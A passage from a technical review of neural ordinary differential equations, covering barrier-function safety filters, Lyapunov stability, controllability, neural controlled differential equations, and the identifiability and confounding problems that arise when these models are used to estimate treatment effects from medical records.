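The fixed filter was safe but kept the car unnecessarily far from the best path. Training the function α reduces this excess caution. The extra computation can be large. In a simpler test, where a spiral had to avoid forbidden areas, computation time rose from 0.003 for the plain model to 0.007 with six adjustable output weights and 0.057 with 100 adjustable hidden weights.

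Xiao and colleagues state that the rule also holds between sampling times. Their theorem proves this under the assumption that the condition is true at every moment, but the algorithm solves the quadratic program only once per step. Between solutions, the state can move to where the last weights are no longer safe, just as the Euler step did. The claim therefore needs short steps or a bound on the change within a step.

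Other methods avoid solving a quadratic program while the model runs. *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds a final layer to the controller that computes a few candidate corrections by formula and picks the closest one that satisfies all the constraints. It also trains α together with the controller. *FI-ODE* (Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022) trains the neural ODE to have the invariance property and then certifies that property, including under disturbances. The paper applies this method to control and, more tentatively, to image classification.

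All these methods need a valid h. Suppose a car 8 metres from a wall travels at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 10²/(2 · 5) = 10 metres to stop, so a crash is unavoidable even though the distance to the wall is still positive. A valid barrier function for this car is therefore the distance minus the stopping distance, not the distance alone. For a robot with many joints and limited motors, finding a valid h can be hard, and Zhao and colleagues assume the user already has one.

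The barrier also rules out some real behavior. The alcohol level in blood falls at a nearly constant rate until the alcohol is gone, but under the condition with α(h) = kh the level can approach zero but never reach it. A larger k lets the model match the real decline more closely, but it also shortens the steps the solver can safely take.

### Guaranteeing that the model settles

Some systems must return to a resting point after a disturbance. The standard tool for proving that they do is a *Lyapunov function* V, which is zero at the resting point and positive elsewhere. If V falls at a rate of at least αV, where α is a positive constant, then V(t) ≤ V(0)e^(−αt) and the state settles at the resting point.

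A common design trains V as a second network and corrects the learned field f₀ only where V would fall too slowly:

f = f₀ − ∇V · max(0, ∇V · f₀ + αV) / ‖∇V‖²

If the network outputs f₀ = x, which pushes the state away from zero, and V = x² with α = 2, the correction subtracts 2x and the result is dx/dt = −x. The barrier filter for a single constraint has the same structure, with h in place of V and the signs reversed.

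This design makes every starting state settle at the same point, which is wrong for many systems. Under dx/dt = −x + x³, a state starting at 0.9 decays to 0.10 by time 3, while one starting at 1.1 goes to infinity at about time 0.88. The starting states that settle at 0, here those between −1 and 1, form the *region of attraction*. At the edge of this region the true rate of change is zero, but the design requires V to keep falling there.

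Harting, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction*, remove this conflict. They force V to change at exactly the rate

−ω(x) (1 − V(x)²)

where ω is a learned function that is zero at the resting point and positive elsewhere. As V approaches 1, the required rate approaches zero. Inside the region V < 1, V falls to zero and the state settles, and no trajectory can cross the edge. The set V < 1 is therefore exactly the region of attraction, and the user can read it off the trained model without a verifier. In the example, V = x² works, with ω = 2x²/(1 + x²).

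Models of this form can provably approximate any sufficiently smooth system on its region of attraction, if the system settles to its resting point exponentially fast. But the user must know where that point is, and the model cannot represent a heartbeat or any other lasting cycle inside the region. A coarse solver can also undo the stability guarantee, as it can undo contraction.

### Straight lines in learned coordinates

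Liu, Wang and Manchester (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Neural ODEs with Guaranteed Safety and Stability*, combine safety and stability for a robot that must travel from any safe position to any safe goal. A network learns an invertible map z = m(x) from the safe set, which may be a winding corridor, to a ball. Inside the ball, the state moves straight towards the goal z*:

dz/dt = λ(z* − z)

The model then maps this motion back into the corridor. A straight line between two points in a ball stays in the ball, so the path in the corridor stays in the safe set for any start and goal.

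The map multiplies every distance by at least μ and at most ν. The robot's distance from its goal is therefore at most (ν/μ)e^(−λt) times the starting distance, and its speed is at most 2λ/μ. If ν/μ is 10 and λ is 1, the remaining distance is at most 1% of the starting distance after 6.9 units of time. Any two trajectories with the same goal also approach each other steadily in the learned coordinates, so the logarithmic norm is negative in those coordinates.

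In the learned coordinates, the equation has an exact solution, z(t) = z(0)e^(−λt) + z*(1 − e^(−λt)). The user can compute a planned path at any set of times by applying the inverse map to this formula. This requires no solver, so the guarantee does not depend on step size.

The method works only for safe sets that an invertible, continuous map can turn into a ball. This excludes a room with a pillar in the middle, for the same reason that a plain neural ODE cannot separate a disc from the ring around it. Liu and colleagues leave sets with holes to future work. The network also learns the safe set from points marked as safe or unsafe. If the data miss a wall, the learned set may include it, and the proof will not detect the mistake. The method also assumes that the robot can move at any commanded velocity, which a car cannot do.

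### A rule needs coordinates with a known meaning

Every construction so far requires a formula for the rule in terms of the hidden state. Such a formula is natural when the state consists of positions, concentrations or voltages. In an image classifier or a latent ODE, the state is a list of learned numbers with no assigned meaning, so nobody can specify which values are safe. White and colleagues list this as a limitation of stabilisation, which needs observations and constraints in the same coordinates.

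Suppose a latent ODE describes a patient by 20 learned numbers, and a decoder network turns them into a blood pressure. A modeller can set h(x) = decoder(x) − 60 and filter the field so that the decoded pressure provably never falls below 60. This guarantee covers only the decoded pressure. If the decoder is wrong about an unusual patient, the real pressure may be 50 while the decoded pressure is 65. The filter also divides by the squared gradient of h, so it becomes unreliable where the decoder's output barely changes with the state.

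Using meaningful coordinates throughout avoids this problem but prevents the model from learning a convenient representation. The model may also lack variables that matter, such as an unmeasured hormone level.

### Whether the input can steer the learned model

A barrier filter that acts through a control input, such as a brake or a voltage, works only if that input can move the state in the required direction. A system is *controllable* if some input can steer it from any state to any other in a given time.

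Islam and Bhadani (2026), in *Control-Theoretic View of Neural ODEs*, test a learned equation dx/dt = f(x, t) + B(x, t)u for this property near one trajectory. They replace the equation by its linear approximation along the trajectory and compute a matrix called the *controllability Gramian*:

W = ∫₀ᵀ S(T, t) B Bᵀ S(T, t)ᵀ dt

S(T, t) is the same sensitivity as before, so the formula adds up the effect that an input at each moment has on the final state. The linear approximation is controllable exactly when W is invertible. For example, if dx₁/dt = −x₁ + u and dx₂/dt = −x₂, the input never affects x₂, so W is not invertible. If instead dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂, the input reaches x₂ through x₁, and W is invertible.

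They trained a neural ODE on 1,500 simulated trajectories of an electrical circuit with a resistor, an inductor and a capacitor. The state was the capacitor's voltage and the current, and the input was the supply voltage. W was invertible along all the trajectories they tested. They used a similar matrix to show that, near those trajectories, the current can be worked out from measurements of the capacitor's voltage over time.

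The test is local and puts no limit on the size of the input. For example, the two-basin equation with an input added, dx/dt = x − x³ + u, has a controllable linear approximation near the resting point at −1. But to move the state from −1 into the other basin, u must exceed 0.385 where the field opposes the motion most strongly, so inputs of at most 0.1 can never move the state out of its basin. Islam and Bhadani make the same point about systems with several resting points and treat an invertible W as evidence about small changes only.

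The invertibility of W is also a property of the learned equation, which may respond to the input differently from the real circuit. The supply voltage was held at 1 volt in the training data, so the data determine the sum f + B but not f and B separately. A model could therefore fit the data perfectly and still predict the wrong response to a change in voltage.

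## Changing the input along the way and predicting interventions

A doctor might ask what would have happened if a patient had received a different dose at hour three. This could mean how the model's prediction would change or how the patient would have responded. A basic neural ODE cannot be used to answer either question, because its starting state determines the whole trajectory and the equation has no input for a dose or measurement at hour three.

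### Putting a whole series into the starting state

Chen and colleagues dealt with later measurements in 2018 by summarising the whole series in the starting state. Their *latent ODE* works as follows:

1. A recurrent network reads the measurements from last to first and outputs a probability distribution over the starting value of a small hidden state.
2. A solver follows the learned equation from a sample of that distribution to any times of interest.
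3. A decoder network turns the hidden state at each time into a predicted measurement.

"Neural Ordinary Differential Equations" tests a latent ODE on 1,000 noisy spirals in the plane, half clockwise and half counterclockwise. Given 30 randomly chosen points out of 100, the latent ODE predicted the next stretch of each spiral with a root-mean-square error of 0.164, compared with 0.394 for a recurrent network. With all 100 points, the gap was smaller, 0.135 against 0.181. The test suits the latent ODE because nothing outside a spiral influences its path after it starts.

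A neural ODE that uses an encoder to infer its starting state is poorly suited to predicting interventions. If we raise the reading at hour three, the encoder infers a different starting state, and the predicted path changes at hour one as well. That is reasonable when the reading is evidence about what kind of patient this is, but a drug given at hour three cannot affect hour one.

### Letting data drive the equation

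A *neural controlled differential equation*, or neural CDE, takes in data while it runs. Kidger, Morrill and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Controlled Differential Equations for Irregular Time Series*, draw a smooth curve u(t) through the measurements, with time itself as an extra coordinate, and let the hidden state follow

dx/dt = f(x) · du/dt

Here f(x) is a matrix with one column for each coordinate of u, so the hidden state responds to changes in the data. One coordinate of u is time, which always changes at rate 1, and its column describes how the state moves when nothing else changes. Without the time coordinate, the hidden state would stay fixed while the dose was constant.

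A modeller could instead feed the value of u into the vector field, as in dx/dt = h(x, u). Kidger and colleagues prove that a neural CDE can represent every equation of this form, but that some neural CDEs cannot be written this way. Suppose u jumps from 0 to 1 within 0.01 hours. The neural CDE dx/dt = du/dt copies the jump exactly. With dx/dt = h(x, u), h must reach about 100 per hour for x to keep up, and a faster jump needs a larger h.

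The right-hand side is still an ordinary vector field, so the usual solvers work. No measurement interrupts the equation, so the adjoint method also works across the whole series. Kidger and colleagues tested the neural CDE on recognising handwritten letters from pen movements, with 30%, 50% or 70% of the readings removed. Its accuracy was between 98.6% and 98.8%, compared with 95.3% to 96.0% for the best competitor. Training used 1.3 megabytes of memory, compared with 14.8 for that competitor.

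The curve through the data can cause problems for counterfactual questions. Neural CDEs have to interpolate the data to build u(t), although Razzaq and colleagues credit them with removing the need for interpolation. Kidger and colleagues use a natural cubic spline, in which every piece depends on all the points. If the readings at times 0, 1 and 2 are all 0 and the last one is changed to 1, the spline at time 0.5 drops from 0 to −0.094, so the hidden state reacts long before the changed reading. Straight lines between readings limit the effect to the interval just before the changed reading. A dosing schedule avoids the problem because the modeller knows its value at every moment.

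A neural CDE can also use how often staff took each measurement, through a counter that rises by one each time. On the sepsis data, this raised the model's score from 0.776 to 0.880, probably because staff measure patients more often when they are worried about them. But if a hospital decided to measure everyone twice as often, a model that had learned this pattern would predict more sepsis, even though the extra measurements would not make anyone ill.

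### A separate state for interventions

In *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations for Intervention Modeling*, Gwak, Sim and colleagues (2020) object to models in which every new input changes the whole hidden state at once. When two balls collide, their velocities jump but their positions do not. Their model, IMODE, therefore keeps one vector for what the observations show about the system and another for the effect of interventions. Only these two vectors can jump, while the main hidden state changes continuously at a rate that depends on both.

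For example, let a be the active amount of a drug and x the body's response, with

da/dt = −2a and dx/dt = −x + a

If a dose at hour three raises a from 0 to 1, x climbs smoothly from 0, peaks at 0.25 about 0.69 hours later and then fades. Giving the dose at hour five instead shifts the curve two hours later.

Gwak and colleagues compared three versions of IMODE with other models on two simulated data sets. In one, other balls hit a moving ball. In the other, random pushes acted on a moving point, and the effect of each push halved at every time step. Each model received the first 10 positions and all the interventions, then predicted the next 40. The table gives mean squared errors on test data. An ODE-RNN is a recurrent network whose hidden state follows a neural ODE between measurements.

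| Model | Colliding balls (× 10⁻²) | Fading pushes (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network given the time gaps | 5.99 | 5.69 |
| ODE-RNN | 2.50 | 2.78 |
| Counterfactual recurrent network | 2.22 | 4.88 |
| IMODE, effect constant until the next intervention | 1.79 | 0.03 |
| IMODE, effect fades | 1.82 | 0.13 |
| IMODE, no assumption about the effect | 1.82 | 0.04 |

The separate state helped a little with the balls and a lot with the pushes. Building the form of the effect into the model did not matter much, since the version with fading effects did worst of the three on fading pushes.

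The pushes came at random, whatever the point was doing, unlike the drugs that doctors prescribe. Points that received a push were therefore like those that did not, as in a randomised trial, so the model could learn the effect of a push by comparing them.

### Why a good fit does not settle what an intervention does

Forcing a variable means replacing its own equation with a constant and using that constant wherever the variable appears in the other equations. To see how this can go wrong, consider two systems:

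A: dx₁/dt = −x₁ and dx₂/dt = −x₂

B: dx₁/dt = −x₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₁

If both variables start at 1, both systems give x₁ = x₂ = e^(−t). No amount of data from this starting point can distinguish them, even without noise. But in system A, x₁ decays by itself, while in system B, x₂ drives it down. If someone holds x₂ at 0, x₁ still falls to 0.37 by time 1 in A, but stays at 1 in B.

A property of a system is *identifiable* if all models that satisfy the modeller's assumptions and fit unlimited, noise-free data agree on it. Here the response of x₁ to an intervention on x₂ is not identifiable. Aliee, Theis and Kilbertus (2021) prove this in *Beyond Predictions in Neural ODEs* with a growing version of the same pair.

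Aliee and colleagues show that a common remedy, preferring the simplest equation that fits, such as the one with the fewest links between variables, doesn't help here because systems A and B both have two links of equal strength. Penalising the squares of the coefficients selects a single system, C, in which both variables change at the rate −(x₁ + x₂)/2. But if the true system is A or B, C predicts the wrong result for the intervention.

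| System | x₁ at time 1, both start at 1 | x₁ at time 1, x₂ held at 0 | x₁ at time 1, start at (1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| B | 0.37 | 1 | 0.96 |
| C | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.53 |

The three systems agree only where x₁ = x₂, so a single series from a start where x₁ ≠ x₂ is enough to tell them apart, as the last column shows. For a linear system with n variables, the data determine the equation once they include the rates at n linearly independent states.

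A neural network is much less constrained than a linear system. Its vector field can take almost any values in regions that no trajectory passed through, and holding a variable fixed usually pushes the system into one of them.

### Recovering the links between variables

Aliee and colleagues then tested how much the problem matters in practice. They trained neural ODEs with a penalty that favours few links between variables. The penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in the product of the network's weight matrices. In a network without nonlinear activations, this product is the system's matrix, and a zero entry means that one variable does not affect another.

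In a nonlinear network, a zero entry in the product of the weights does not always rule out a link, although they state that it does. Two routes through the network can cancel in the product without cancelling in the output. In f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x), the product of the weights is 1 − 1 = 0, yet f falls from 0.76 at x = 0 to 0.004 at x = 3. But they infer the links in nonlinear networks from the derivatives of the trained field along the data, which would reveal this one.

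The method was applied to random linear systems with 10, 20 and 50 variables. Each cell in the table gives the share of true links found, then the share of absent links correctly left out.

| Variables | No noise | Noise of 0.1 | Noise of 0.1, 70% of readings dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95%, 98% | 68%, 74% | 60%, 51% |
| 20 | 82%, 97% | 79%, 82% | 48%, 65% |
| 50 | 71%, 92% | 65%, 90% | 68%, 89% |

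The method found most links with clean data, but with noisy and sparse data its results for ten variables were not much better than guessing each link at random.

The intervention tests used models trained on undisturbed data, whose equations were then changed. One test made a coefficient eight times as large in a linear system with three variables, as a rise in temperature might speed up a reaction. Another held one variable at 0.4. The predictions closely followed the true behaviour, and a variable that did not depend on the changed one correctly stayed the same. A test on a predator–prey system held each population at 1 in turn. The trained model correctly predicted exponential growth or decay in the other population but got the size wrong, because exponentials magnify small errors in the learned equation. The results are shown as plots without error figures.

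Aliee and colleagues conclude that non-identifiability was not a serious obstacle in their experiments, but this is partly because of the test systems they chose. They drew the matrices of the linear systems at random, and a random system almost never keeps two variables exactly equal. Variables in real systems can stay much closer to equal. For example, two hormones released by the same gland may rise and fall together in every patient, which makes it hard to tell from the data which one has the effect. Aliee and colleagues' method also assumes that the data include every relevant variable.

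### Treatment effects from medical records

Suppose a drug shrinks large tumours from 10 cm to 8 cm and small ones from 4 cm to 3 cm. Half the patients have large tumours, and doctors treat 80% of them but only 20% of the others. Tumours then average 7.0 cm in the treated patients and 5.2 cm in the untreated ones. A model trained without the original sizes would predict that the drug adds 1.8 cm, when on average it removes 1.5 cm.

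The tumour's original size is a *confounder*, a variable that affects both the treatment and the outcome. If the records include it, a model can compare patients with tumours of the same original size. If they do not, it is a *hidden confounder*, and adding more patients would not help, because the same records could come from a world in which the drug is harmful.

The problem gets harder over time, because each treatment changes the tumour and the tumour's size influences the next treatment. Neural ODEs do not address this by themselves, as *Counterfactual Probabilistic Diffusion with Expert Models* (2025) points out. Seedat, Imrie and colleagues therefore built TE-CDE, a model for treatment effects that uses two neural CDEs, in *Continuous-Time Modeling of Counterfactual Outcomes Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations* (2022). The first processes the patient's measurements, treatments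 and outcomes up to now. The second starts from the resulting hidden state and follows a treatment schedule that the user chooses.

Reading the output as the effect of the schedule requires three assumptions:

- *Consistency*: a patient's recorded outcome is the outcome that the treatment they received would produce.
- *Overlap*: whatever a patient's history, there was some chance of treatment and some chance of no treatment.
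- *Sequential randomisation*: given the recorded history, treatment decisions don't depend on anything else that affects later outcomes. In other words, there are no hidden confounders.

Records can show whether overlap is plausible, but they cannot show that hidden confounders are absent.

### Balancing and its limits

TE-CDE is also trained to keep its hidden state from revealing which treatment a patient received. One network predicts the outcome from the hidden state and another predicts the treatment. The loss penalises errors in the predicted outcome and hidden states that make the treatment predictable. This is meant to give treated and untreated patients similar hidden states, which should make predictions more reliable for rare combinations of history and treatment.

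Seedat and colleagues argue that this loses no information, because running a differential equation backwards recovers the earlier state. But the two aims conflict, because if the hidden state still contained the tumour's original size, which predicts treatment, it would predict treatment too. Perfect balance would therefore remove the confounder from the model and bring back the wrong answer of 1.8 cm in the example above. Partial balancing can still help. When Seedat and colleagues switched balancing off, the error rose in every scenario they simulated.

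### What simulated patients can test

Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, so researchers test these models on simulated patients. Seedat and colleagues used an established model of lung tumours under chemotherapy and radiotherapy. In their simulation, larger tumours are more likely to receive treatment, and the parameter γ controls how strongly size affects that chance. At γ = 2, a tumour with an average diameter of 2 cm has a 33% chance of chemotherapy and one of 11 cm has a 67% chance. At γ = 10, the chances are 3% and 97%. Overlap still holds, but the data contain few treated small tumours to learn from.

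At γ = 4, with treated patients measured more often than untreated ones, the typical error of TE-CDE was 1.18% of the largest possible tumour volume, or about 14 cubic centimetres. Two recurrent networks designed to estimate treatment effects had errors of 1.57% and 3.06%. All the models got worse as γ rose. At γ = 10, TE-CDE's error was 36% below that of the better recurrent network, and it chose the best treatment about ten percentage points more often.

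The comparison favours TE-CDE because the recurrent networks need regular time steps, so the researchers had to fill in the irregular data for them. More importantly, treatment in the simulation depends only on tumour size, which the model receives as an input. Apart from changes in size between measurements, the simulation has no hidden confounder. The errors therefore measure how well the method works when its main assumption is true, but not whether that assumption holds in a hospital.

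### Uncertainty about the effect

TE-CDE gives a single prediction for each schedule. *Bayesian Neural Controlled Differential Equations for Treatment Effect Estimation* (Hess, Melnychuk and colleagues, 2023) replaces the fixed weights with random ones that vary over time according to a learned random process. Solving the equation with many samples of the weights gives a range of outcomes, which reflects both the noise in the outcomes and the uncertainty about the weights. That uncertainty should be larger for patients unlike those in the training data.

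On a version of the same tumour simulation, the new model's 95% to 99% intervals almost always contained at least the stated share of outcomes. The researchers obtained TE-CDE's intervals by randomly switching off parts of the network. These intervals were wider but often contained less than the stated share, partly because the technique covers uncertainty about the weights but not noise in the outcomes. Setting aside the patients with the most uncertain predictions reduced the new model's error on the rest. For TE-CDE, this worked about as well as setting patients aside at random.

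Hess and colleagues make the same three assumptions as TE-CDE, so their intervals do not account for the risk of a hidden confounder. If the records lack the original tumour size, more data would narrow the interval around the wrong answer of 1.8 cm.

Other work from 2025 and 2026 changes what the models estimate. *Time After Time* (2025) notes that models like TE-CDE can evaluate a fixed schedule, such as chemotherapy on days 1, 8 and 15, but not a rule that makes the schedule depend on the patient's response, such as "treat whenever the tumour exceeds 3 cm". These models also cannot estimate the effect of changing how often patients are treated. *Counterfactual Probabilistic Diffusion with Expert Models* and *Observable Neural ODEs for Identifiable Causal Forecasting in Continuous Time* (2026) aim to estimate the full probability distribution of the outcome under a treatment path.

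The timing of measurements can also bias the results when sicker patients are measured more often. Hess and colleagues tested a correction that weights each measurement by the inverse of its expected frequency, so that a patient measured five times as often does not count five times as much. The review *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026) warns that handling irregular times well does not make a model causally valid. It also calls counterfactual predictions fragile unless researchers measure the predictions' uncertainty and test them thoroughly.

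### A contrast with a stated causal condition

*Neural ODE enhanced linear mixed effect models for estimating complex association patterns* (Li, Clairon and colleagues, 2026) explicitly distinguishes the model's predictions from causal effects. It combines a neural ODE with a linear mixed-effects model, a standard statistical model that splits an outcome into a shared trend, individual deviations and noise. The neural ODE takes changing measurements, such as body mass index, as input, and its hidden state provides the variables for the mixed-effects model.

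To measure an association, researchers replace everyone's BMI history with one path, such as a constant 23, and compute the trained model's average predicted outcome. They do the same for another path, such as a constant 28, and subtract one average from the other. This *contrast* equals a causal effect if the other variables satisfy the *back-door criterion*. These variables must block every route that links BMI to the outcome other than BMI's own effect, and BMI must not affect any of them.

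They checked the calculation on semi-synthetic data, which combined the real ages, sexes and education levels of 5,859 people with simulated BMI histories and test scores. In one scenario, BMI affected a cognitive score gradually, and ten years at a BMI of 28 instead of 23 lowered the score by 2.50 points. The model's estimate was on average 4% too large, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in 92% to 98% of the simulated data sets, depending on the year. An ordinary mixed model that uses only the current BMI could not represent this effect.

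They then applied the method to 7,324 people aged 65 or over in three French cities, followed for up to 12 years. The model predicted the steepest decline in verbal fluency for people whose BMI fell and the best scores for those whose BMI gradually rose. Its forecasts for held-out participants were somewhat more accurate than the ordinary mixed model's, with a mean squared error of 26.6 against 28.8.

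Li and colleagues call this result an association and regard falling BMI as a sign of early brain disease. Earlier work on the same cohort found that the BMI of people who later developed dementia began to diverge from that of others about seven years before diagnosis. On this reading, early disease is a hidden confounder that causes both weight loss and poorer scores, so the back-door criterion fails and the result doesn't show that gaining weight would protect older people's minds.

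The contrast also changes BMI while keeping blood sugar and blood pressure at their recorded values. Weight affects both, so even without the disease, the contrast would leave out any harm or benefit that passes through them. Finding out whether gaining weight helps would take a trial that changes people's weight, or a measure of early disease to include in the model.
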